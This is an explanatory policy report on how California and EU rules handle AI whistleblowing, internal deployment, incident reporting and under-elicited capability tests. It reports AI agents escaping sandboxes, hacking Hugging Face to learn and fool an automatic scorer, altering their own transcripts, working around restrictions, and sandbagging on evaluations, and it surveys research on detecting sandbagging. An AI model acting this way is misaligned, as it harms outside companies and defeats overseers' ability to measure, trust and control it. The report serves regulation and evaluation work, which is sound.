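Colleagues do not decide independently whether to report a problem, because they have the same managers, sign similar contracts and own shares in the same company. If 100 people know about a problem and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99 per cent. If instead each person has a 10 per cent chance of reporting at half of all companies, and everyone at the other half is too frightened to speak, the average is still 5 per cent. But the chance of at least one report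 falls to 50 per cent, because nobody at the frightened companies will report however many people know. People in a large group may also each assume that someone else will report the problem.

Perhaps only a few people will know that a published test result differs from the true one. They must have seen both, and a specialist who runs the cyber test may never check the system card. Automation reduces the number further. If software agents run the test and write the summary, perhaps two engineers will look at the raw scores. If each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a discrepancy, the chance of a report is about 10 per cent. Those two also could not expect to stay anonymous, so they would probably be less willing to report than members of a larger team. A company could easily increase the number of informed people by showing everyone who worked on a test the draft system card before publication.

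### False and mistaken tips

An honest employee can still be mistaken. For example, the run that scored 26 might have used servers whose passwords had leaked into the model's instructions, which would have been a good reason to discard it. Other employees may exaggerate because of a grudge. SB 53 protects reasonable mistakes, but an employee can use the anonymous internal channel in good faith and still lack protection. If the company identifies and punishes them, they need reasonable cause to claim protection under section 1107.1.

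Even moderately good screening leaves many false leads. Suppose 10 of every 100 tips are true, and the office's first check keeps 80 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. The office will keep 8 true tips and 18 false ones, so fewer than a third of its open cases will be based on true tips. The SEC received 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

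California will receive far fewer tips, but they may be harder to judge. A lawyer can see that a system card leaves out a promised test, but only someone who knows how to test models can judge whether ten attempts would have changed the score, or whether the company had a sound reason to discard a run. If checking such a tip takes three weeks, one engineer can handle about 15 a year. An office without an engineer would have to hire outside experts, many of whom work with the developers, or set the tip aside.

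LawAI urges the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to acquire this expertise. It also warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature an anonymized, aggregated report each year on the tips from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

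## Checking tests of models that stay inside the company

Anyone can test a released model, at least roughly. But customers, competitors and outside researchers have no access to a model that a developer runs only for its own staff, and they may not know it exists. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, calls this kind of use internal deployment. It is most concerned about companies that let such models do AI research on their own.

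Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a developer's staff will probably be the first to use its most capable models, and may run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. They expect the gap between internal and public models to widen if AI speeds up developers' own research.

### When each law first applies

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January. In March its staff test a snapshot on the 40 practice servers, and the model breaks into 4. From April the model works inside the company as an agent, writing code and running experiments. The company releases it in September.

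| Stage | California | European Union | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: training starts | SB 53 covers the developer as soon as it begins a run meant to exceed 10^26 operations | Provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will | Perhaps a data centre's power use |
| March: staff test a snapshot | Developer must follow its framework; it must report critical safety incidents once the model has passed 10^26 operations | Evaluation duties, if the Act covers the model yet | Usually nothing |
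| April: the model works as an internal agent | Developer sends OES a summary of any internal-use assessment | Disputed | Leaks, or damage outside the company |
| September: release | Developer publishes summaries of its assessments and results | All duties apply | The model and its system card |

If the company cancels the release, California never requires it to publish the March result. SB 53 requires publication only when a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define "extensively."

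New York and Illinois will follow much the same sequence from 2027. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the Illinois act names development as a trigger for regulation, although its main disclosure duties begin at deployment.

### California's confidential summaries

An earlier version of SB 53 would have also made developers publish their assessments of internal models. Lawmakers removed this duty in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set in writing. OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

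The duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* warns that a developer can therefore limit what the state learns by testing less. A company that never tests its internal agent for hacking has no result to summarise, and would break the law only if it had promised such a test in its framework.

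OES also has few ways to check what it receives. SB 53 gives it no specific power to demand the transcripts behind a summary, so an official who reads "4 of 40" can't find out how many attempts the staff made unless the company volunteers that number or another agency uses its general investigative powers. The act lets OES pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, federal authorities and other state agencies, but according to LawAI it doesn't authorise OES to share the internal-use summaries. On a strict reading, OES could not even show a suspicious summary to the Attorney General, the official who can sue.

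A false summary would probably still break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which also covers non-public ones, but somebody has to suspect that the summary is false. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. For internal models, journalists and researchers don't have a published summary to question.

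### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

The AI Act places its duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects the provisions that matter for models still inside a company, and several of them favour the developers.

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, including for its own use. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market. The definition of these models in Article 3(63) excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before release. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads this exemption as removing pre-market testing from the Act's incident-reporting rules.

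However, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers were unsure how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems, which amounts to a real-world test the developer did not intend.

Supporters of wider coverage also rely on recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that an internal model can fall under the Act if a product depends on it. The Commission's guidelines likewise treat such use as one way of placing a model on the market. The preamble also limits the research exclusion to models used "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". Andrš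 (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that companies cannot assume an in-house model is out of scope.

The guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. A provider planning a European release would therefore have to comply during development, although some lawyers think the AI Office cannot enforce anything until the launch.

In the example, the Commission would have a good argument from April if the agent was writing essential code for a chatbot sold in Europe. The argument would be weak if the model was a prototype that a few researchers used for experiments and that the company never meant to release. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, which could take a narrower view in both cases.

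### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

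Two models were involved. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, while the tests were under way. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI never intended to release it, so the public would not have received a system card for it.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, makes it possible to compare what people knew inside and outside the company.

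| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team noticed |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff, who advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had compromised an internal system and took it offline | Incident responders; senior security staff did not realise how the agents were communicating |
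| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but did not know who was responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | The public, though not the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data | Neither company saw the connection |
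| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity in its own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and made the connection | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted responsibility | The public |

The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in the state's lawsuit over the incident. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its first public statement (2026), OpenAI instead said its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity.

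The technical report helps reconcile the two versions. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned later activity inside its own network, and its staff saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore detected the later activity itself but needed the victim's evidence to learn what its models had done a week earlier.

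If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, the public might not have heard of them. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed containment failures. The other developers' silence is weak evidence that they had no failures, since OpenAI took a week to recognise the Hugging Face intrusion.

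The incident also casts doubt on the test. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts and told Fortune that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Someone who received only the scores could have mistaken cheating for skill at the tasks, and would not have learned that the models could attack a real company.

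### Whether the law required a report

Under the American state laws, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require far worse harm than any reported at Hugging Face. KQED slightly overstated the law when it wrote that California expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because the fourth kind, deception of the developer, excludes only tests designed to provoke that deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

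Arnold and Llerena thought it would be hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the fourth category also requires. When they wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood later found that agents had altered transcripts of their own activity. That makes deception easier to argue but does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. LawAI adds that the prototype may have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case it would not count as a frontier model.

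OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it had to, but their reasoning depends heavily on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and lawyers generally take "property" to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches. Sol was already on the market when the agents broke into Hugging Face, so its involvement could trigger a duty to report the whole incident, including the prototype's part in it. On this argument, the prototype alone could not have triggered the duty.

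In another incident, in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office later requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

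### Anthropic's delayed disclosures

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. In October it disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

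In one test in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. The police had the tip all along, but they had marked it as spam, and nothing about it would have led them to an AI company's test.

The Australian government waited even longer to learn about a breach of a Medicare data portal. An OpenAI agent got into the portal in June, and the government heard about it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

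### What outsiders can learn without access

Damage to a third party is hard for a developer to hide and may reveal a model nobody knew about, but only if the victim notices the damage, traces it and speaks up. Hugging Face had a capable security team and still needed OpenAI's help to identify the source. Damage also reveals little about most assessments. If a company seals its test environment perfectly and gives the model only one attempt per server, no outsider will be harmed. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may leave no trace outside the company.

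Computing and energy use can show that a company is able to train a large model. As a rough calculation, if one modern AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training with 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days. The chips and their cooling might draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a site of that size, but not whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

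Testing uses too little power for outsiders to notice. If each of the 400 hacking attempts produced 100,000 tokens, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 8 × 10^18 operations for the whole test, less than a ten-millionth of the operations used in training. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this test from one with ten times as much effort, so energy records can't reveal under-elicitation.

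Leaks can reveal a model's existence, its nickname and what worries its developers. They seldom include complete scores or settings, and a journalist usually can't check the leaks against the logs. But they can still give a regulator enough information to ask the company about a specific model.

A system card published at release may describe tests from months earlier, which a regulator can compare with what the developer told OES at the time. If the developer reported a score of 4 out of 40 in April and 26 out of 40 in September, the regulator could ask whether the model had improved or the first test was too weak. This comparison comes too late to affect the months of internal use, and regulators can't make it for models that are never released.

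Embedded reviewers can see far more than any other outsider, but the company usually decides what they examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the limits of the investigation as more frightening than its findings. Reviewers also depend on the company's logs and alerts, and METR's 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

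Only embedded review could show that a test of an internal model was too weak. The other signals can alert a regulator to a model or an incident worth asking about.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about an internal model. A description of its abilities could show foreign intelligence services what is worth stealing and show rivals which research directions are working. Writing reports also takes up the time of skilled staff, who should be containing the incident if one is under way.

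Security and trade secrets are much better reasons to avoid publication than to deny a regulator access. A cleared reviewer, vetted by the government and bound to secrecy, could examine the model at the company and take away only a conclusion, leaving the weights and transcripts there. In the example, the reviewer might choose ten of the 40 servers and give the March snapshot ten attempts at each, for a total of only 100 attempts. If the reported 4 of 40 came from ten attempts per server, the model should break into about one of the ten. If staff had given it only one attempt per server, it should break into six or seven. But a model that sandbagged in the first test might do so again in the second.

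Cost is a weaker objection for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, particularly when they have already done the assessment and only need to summarise it. To reduce the burden further, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could send a brief notice during an incident and a full report afterwards. They also suggest regular reports on a fixed schedule, which would avoid the rush of assessments before a release. They argue that the law should set minimum requirements for those assessments, so that companies don't save effort by looking less closely.

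LawAI proposes replacing California's internal-use summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk. Its proposal would also let OES compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts, and require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. California may adopt some of these ideas, since Executive Order N-9-26 requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law, including a broader definition of reportable incidents.

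Bastians and Herbosch propose rewarding companies that voluntarily report incidents, possibly with protection from sanctions similar to the protection for people who report aviation incidents. This might have encouraged OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident. It would not have led to an earlier report about Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know until 20 July that it had anything to report. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would address that problem more directly.

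## Proving that a developer's tests understated a dangerous capability

A regulator that has the tested snapshot can rerun the developer's test and may get a much higher score, but that alone doesn't show that the developer broke the law. The regulator must also identify a duty to test to some standard and show that the developer's effort fell below that standard. If the case is about a false statement, the regulator will usually also have to show that the developer knew its original score was too low, or was unreasonable to believe that score.

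California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion centres on the allegation that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper containment or monitoring. The Attorney General relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A claim that a test score was too low would need other evidence.

### The duty to elicit

In California the duty comes mainly from the developer's own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these documents, quotes OpenAI's promise of "concerted efforts at capability elicitation". OpenAI says this includes fine-tuning the model (training it further) on the capability being tested, or giving it good prompts and scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and retry. It also says its effort should match the resources of the attackers it worries about. The graders gave the passage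 75 per cent, partly because OpenAI didn't say what resources it assumed those attackers had. Under this wording, the Attorney General would have a good case against a hacking test that gave the model no tools, but a weaker one against a test that allowed ten attempts when an attacker might make fifty.

The regulator can enforce such a promise without proving bad faith, because the penalty section, which Public.Law reproduces, doesn't mention knowledge or intent. A developer that broke its promise by mistake is still in breach, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

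Bad faith matters more if the regulator alleges a false or misleading statement, because the bill has a good-faith exception. The exception covers only statements that were both honest and reasonable, so a sincere but careless belief is not enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exception among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

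The EU's Code of Practice describes the duty in far more detail. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. They must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and the tools that customers are likely to have. Their testers should also get:

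- enough time, for which the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases
- enough computing power for long runs and repeats
- engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score
- access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines best practice as whatever method providers accept as the best at the time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests were just as weak.

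### Three causes of a low score

Tests may have understated a capability because staff made little effort, perhaps with a release approaching. The developer may also have held back on purpose, for instance by making one attempt per task because it expected the model to cross the threshold with ten. Or the model may have sandbagged. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could cause this by mistake if it tried to remove a dangerous ability but only hid it.

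| Cause | What a retest would probably find | Evidence of the cause | Likely result in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited effort | The score rises with ordinary tools, more attempts or a larger budget | Attempts that stopped at a limit; equally small budgets in other tests | A breach if the framework promised more |
| Deliberate restraint | The same rise | Discarded high-scoring runs; messages about the threshold; far more effort on commercial tests | A breach of any such promise, and a false statement if the developer presented the score as a fair measure |
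| Sandbagging | Perhaps little change with more attempts, but a jump after further training | Flaws the model found and did not use; signs in its reasoning or internal activity | Probably nothing, unless the developer caused it, knew of it or had promised to check for it |

A retest can't show whether a developer made a limited effort or deliberately held back, because the model behaves the same way in both cases. Investigators can learn why the company stopped at one attempt only from its records and staff. A signatory to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that did nothing to reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, would fall short of the code even if it didn't know its model was sandbagging.

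### How far more effort raises scores

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much scores depend on the computing power a model uses during a test. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They ran six models on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and let each run use more tokens than published tests usually allow. The models could also submit another answer, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

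| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain from the higher limit | Average gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
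| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The researchers also counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, even if the model later gave a different answer.

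Higher limits produce only small gains on the two software benchmarks, partly because the usual limits are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, reports a rise of about 25 per cent on those benchmarks when the limit increases from 1 million to 10 million tokens. In a lawsuit, each side's expert could truthfully quote whichever figure suited their client.

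The effect is large for hacking. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time went from those that would take a skilled person about 2 hours to those that would take 14. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance in simulated attacks on whole networks rose with computing power and did not level off.

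These tests are not very expensive. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At those prices, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000, and at most $60,000, plus staff time. The Code of Practice's rules on protecting models from theft assume that outside attackers may spend up to €1 million on an operation, so a large developer could hardly argue that a serious attacker couldn't afford ten attempts.

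But more effort doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that most test settings had little effect on success, and that two models achieved the vast majority of their successes with fewer than 2.5 million tokens. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), extra spending raised scores unevenly on a hacking benchmark, and on a network defense benchmark the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones. A regulator therefore has to test the developer's model on the same kind of task, rather than add an average gain from the literature to the developer's score.

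### How well auditors detect hidden ability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models are increasingly likely to recognise tests and behave differently in them. Proving that a model hid an ability is much harder than proving that staff made only one attempt.

Taylor and colleagues, also mostly from AISI, staged a contest between two small teams of researchers. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to hide abilities. The other team, the auditors, had to identify which models were sandbagging. To win, they had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50 per cent confident that any honest model was, and support every accusation with evidence that a referee could follow. A court would probably want similar levels of confidence and evidence.

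After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had accused all three honest models of sandbagging and declared one of the sandbaggers the only model fit for release. They then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct solution exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

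The researchers later found that this kind of training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The auditors had run out of time to use it on every task. But the training also raised some honest models' scores by about ten points, and it raised one sandbagger's hacking score by about 35 points, although the model had hidden only 13. A jump after training is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability or show how much. The experiment was also small, and models that sandbag without being trained to may be easier or harder to detect than models trained to do it.

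Earlier work was more encouraging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and Roger deliberately hid abilities in models, then often recovered them by training the models on a few good demonstrations. They warned that this might fail where nobody could supply good demonstrations, for example if the model was better at the task than any human. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions with better prompts alone, but on a coding task their most resistant model needed further training.

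Methods that need fewer resources are useful mainly for deciding which models to examine. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for unlikely patterns in models' answers, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. The method caught at least 80 per cent of models instructed to change their behaviour on some questions, while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of ordinary models. It missed most models that changed their behaviour on every question. The study used questions about whether models refuse harmful requests, so the method may work less well on tests of ability.

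A score far below chance can also be evidence that a model is underperforming on purpose. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing yields about 25 right answers, so a model that gets only 10 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The method also doesn't work for hacking tasks, because a model will almost never solve them by guessing.

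Asking the model whether it sandbagged is even less reliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary model not trained to sandbag falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, and a smaller one did so on 6 of 11. Because these methods are so weak, a regulator will usually do better to build its case on how hard the staff tried to elicit the capability, which it can establish from the logs, than on what the model was hiding.

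### A retest in numbers

Suppose a developer tests its model on 100 hacking tasks, with a threshold of 50. It gives the model one attempt per task and no tools, and reports that the model solved 38. The regulator tests the same snapshot with tools and ten attempts per task, and the model solves 61.

If the two results are independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them, which measures how far it would typically vary by chance, is √(0.38 × 0.62/100 + 0.61 × 0.39/100), or about 0.069. The observed difference of 0.23 is about 3.3 times as large. If the model had the same chance of success in both tests, a difference this large would appear only about once in a thousand times.

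If both tests used the same 100 tasks, it is better to compare the results task by task. Suppose the model solved 38 tasks in the original test, then solved 36 of those and 25 others in the retest. Its result changed on 27 tasks, and 25 of those changes were from failure to success, which makes luck an even poorer explanation.

The developer will probably not blame luck, though. It will point out that the regulator changed both the tools and the number of attempts. The regulator should therefore test all four combinations, which might give these results:

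| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 40 | 47 |
| Ten attempts per task | 54 | 61 |

The score of 40 under the original conditions is close to the reported 38, so the developer seems to have reported its test honestly. If the score had been 58, almost three standard errors above 38, the regulator would have reason to suspect that the developer had left out a run or tested a different snapshot. The regulator could then have a simpler case, based on a false statement.

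The regulator must also establish what the threshold of 50 measures. If the framework refers to tasks solved in one attempt, the fairest comparison is with 47, which is still below the threshold. If it refers to what a determined attacker could get the model to do, 61 is the relevant score. Hackers can often tell whether they have broken in and try again if they haven't, so ten attempts may be realistic. Ten attempts are less realistic if one failure would alert the victim, or if the attacker is designing a biological agent and can't quickly find out whether the design works.

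The regulator should also choose its set-ups before it starts testing. Suppose its expert tries 20 set-ups that would each solve 45 tasks on average, with scores that vary independently and have a standard error of 5. The best of the 20 scores will be about 54 through luck alone. An expert who reported only that score would be selecting results in the same way the regulator is supposed to be investigating.

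Even a careful retest shows only that the first test understated what the model could do. To show negligence, the regulator needs evidence that a competent developer would have given the model tools and more attempts at the time.

### What the developer knew and could have done

A developer's own commercial benchmarks may show that it could have tested a dangerous capability more thoroughly. If it gave the same model tools and ten attempts per task to get a high coding score for its launch, it clearly had the means to do so in its safety tests. Meta's 27 private variants on the LMArena leaderboard show how hard a company may work on a score that helps it sell a model. The commercial and safety tasks must be similar, however. A higher token limit added almost nothing on the medical benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues used, so a developer could reasonably set a lower limit there. The company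 may also reply that separate teams ran the tests and that the safety team had less time. That might rebut an accusation of bad faith, but it would not excuse breaking a promise in the company's framework.

Internal messages are the best evidence of intent. A message saying "We only have two days" suggests limited effort, while "ten attempts will put us over 50" suggests deliberate restraint. An engineer's unanswered warning that one attempt was too few doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive, but it would make it hard for the company to claim that it reasonably relied on the score. The complaint against OpenAI similarly compares the company's public assurances about strict control with the signs of escaped agents that it allegedly ignored or missed.

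Expert witnesses can describe what other developers were doing on the date of the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the elicitation methods that eight developers reported. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges for GPT-5, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic used flexible token limits for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all three companies gave their models tools. The other five developers reported nothing about elicitation. Those five may have done more than they published, but an expert could not truthfully say that the whole industry had adopted these methods by late 2025.

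Outside researchers sometimes get a higher score from a model before its developer publishes a lower one. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives an old example involving Claude Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic reported 0.21 on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51. In such a case, the developer could have known that its result was too low. The article calls its examples "cherry-picked", so they can't show how common such gaps were.

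Discoveries by users after release are weaker evidence, because users may have tools that did not exist when the developer ran its test, or a different version of the model. These discoveries are most persuasive when users make them within days of release, using tools the developer already had.

### The developer's defences

Developers will often accuse the regulator of judging an old test by new standards, and for hacking tests run before late 2025, they may well be right. According to AISI, a larger token budget had rarely changed the results, but this began to change with models released around November 2025. AISI itself had been using a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to track how fast hacking ability was growing. In March 2026 it published evidence that tests with modest limits understated what models could do. A low limit was ordinary practice in the summer of 2025, but a developer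 that used the same limit in the summer of 2026 would need to explain why.

The regulator can answer this defence by using only tools and methods that were available on the date of the test. It should also ask what the developer did when it learned of a better method. The state laws don't require a developer to correct an old test, but a developer that repeats the old score in a later document is making a new statement, which it must reasonably believe at that time.

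A developer may also say that it no longer has the snapshot. The state laws don't require developers to keep one, so it may have been deleted for innocent reasons. The regulator can test the released version instead, but the developer will argue that later training improved it. Transcripts of the original tests may help more. If the model failed 62 tasks and was still making progress on 40 of them when it reached the token limit, the limit was probably too low. If it stopped early each time, a higher limit might have changed little.

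The lack of an agreed standard is a stronger defence. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, described elicitation as "part science, part craft" and said that the field still had to establish shared practices. Competent experts could easily disagree about whether a test needs ten attempts or thirty, but they could still agree that a test was inadequate. Under AISI's own checklist, its staff should make sure models have appropriate tools and fix obvious failures, so few would defend testing a model's hacking ability without giving it a command line.

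Developers in the three American states can also plead good faith as a defence if the regulator accuses them of making a false statement. This defence is fairly strong for a company that published its token limit, its number of attempts and its reasons for choosing them, because readers could judge the score. It is weaker for a company that knew its model's score was still rising when the test stopped but presented the result as the most the model could do.

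### Shifting the burden of proof and requiring a margin

The developer has the snapshot, the logs and the staff who know why the test stopped at one attempt, which is a reason to make it justify its methods. SB 53 already shifts the burden of proof to developers in a similar way when a whistleblower sues over retaliation.

The law could not fairly require a developer to prove that nobody will ever get a higher score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* takes a less pessimistic view and treats the effectiveness of elicitation as "a messy empirical question". Even on that view, a developer could rarely be certain that no higher score was possible, so a rule that demanded certainty would put even honest developers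 in breach.

A more workable rule would be based on the developer's effort. The regulator would first have to show that the model crosses the threshold when tested with methods that were available on the date of the original test. The developer would then have to prove that it had good reasons not to use them. Requiring a retest first would prevent a regulator from forcing a developer into an expensive defence on suspicion alone.

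The European code partly does this. Signatories recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, which a score of 38 from single attempts without tools would rarely do. They must also be able to justify their choice of method if the AI Office asks.

A safety margin would reduce the need to argue later about how hard the developer tried in its tests. METR's sample *safety security framework* includes margins for measurement uncertainty, and the code requires one when a company claims that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one. If the developer in the example had to allow 15 points for imperfect elicitation, it would have to add safeguards at a score of 35. Its own result of 38 would be high enough to trigger that requirement, so the regulator would not need a retest.

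The right margin depends on the task. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, average gains from higher token limits ranged from almost nothing to about 12 points. A developer could avoid guessing the margin by testing its model at several limits and publishing all the results. If the model solved 38 tasks with 1 million tokens per task and four more each time the limit doubled, it would solve 50 at 8 million. The developer could keep raising the limit until the score levelled off or the cost exceeded what the relevant attackers could afford.

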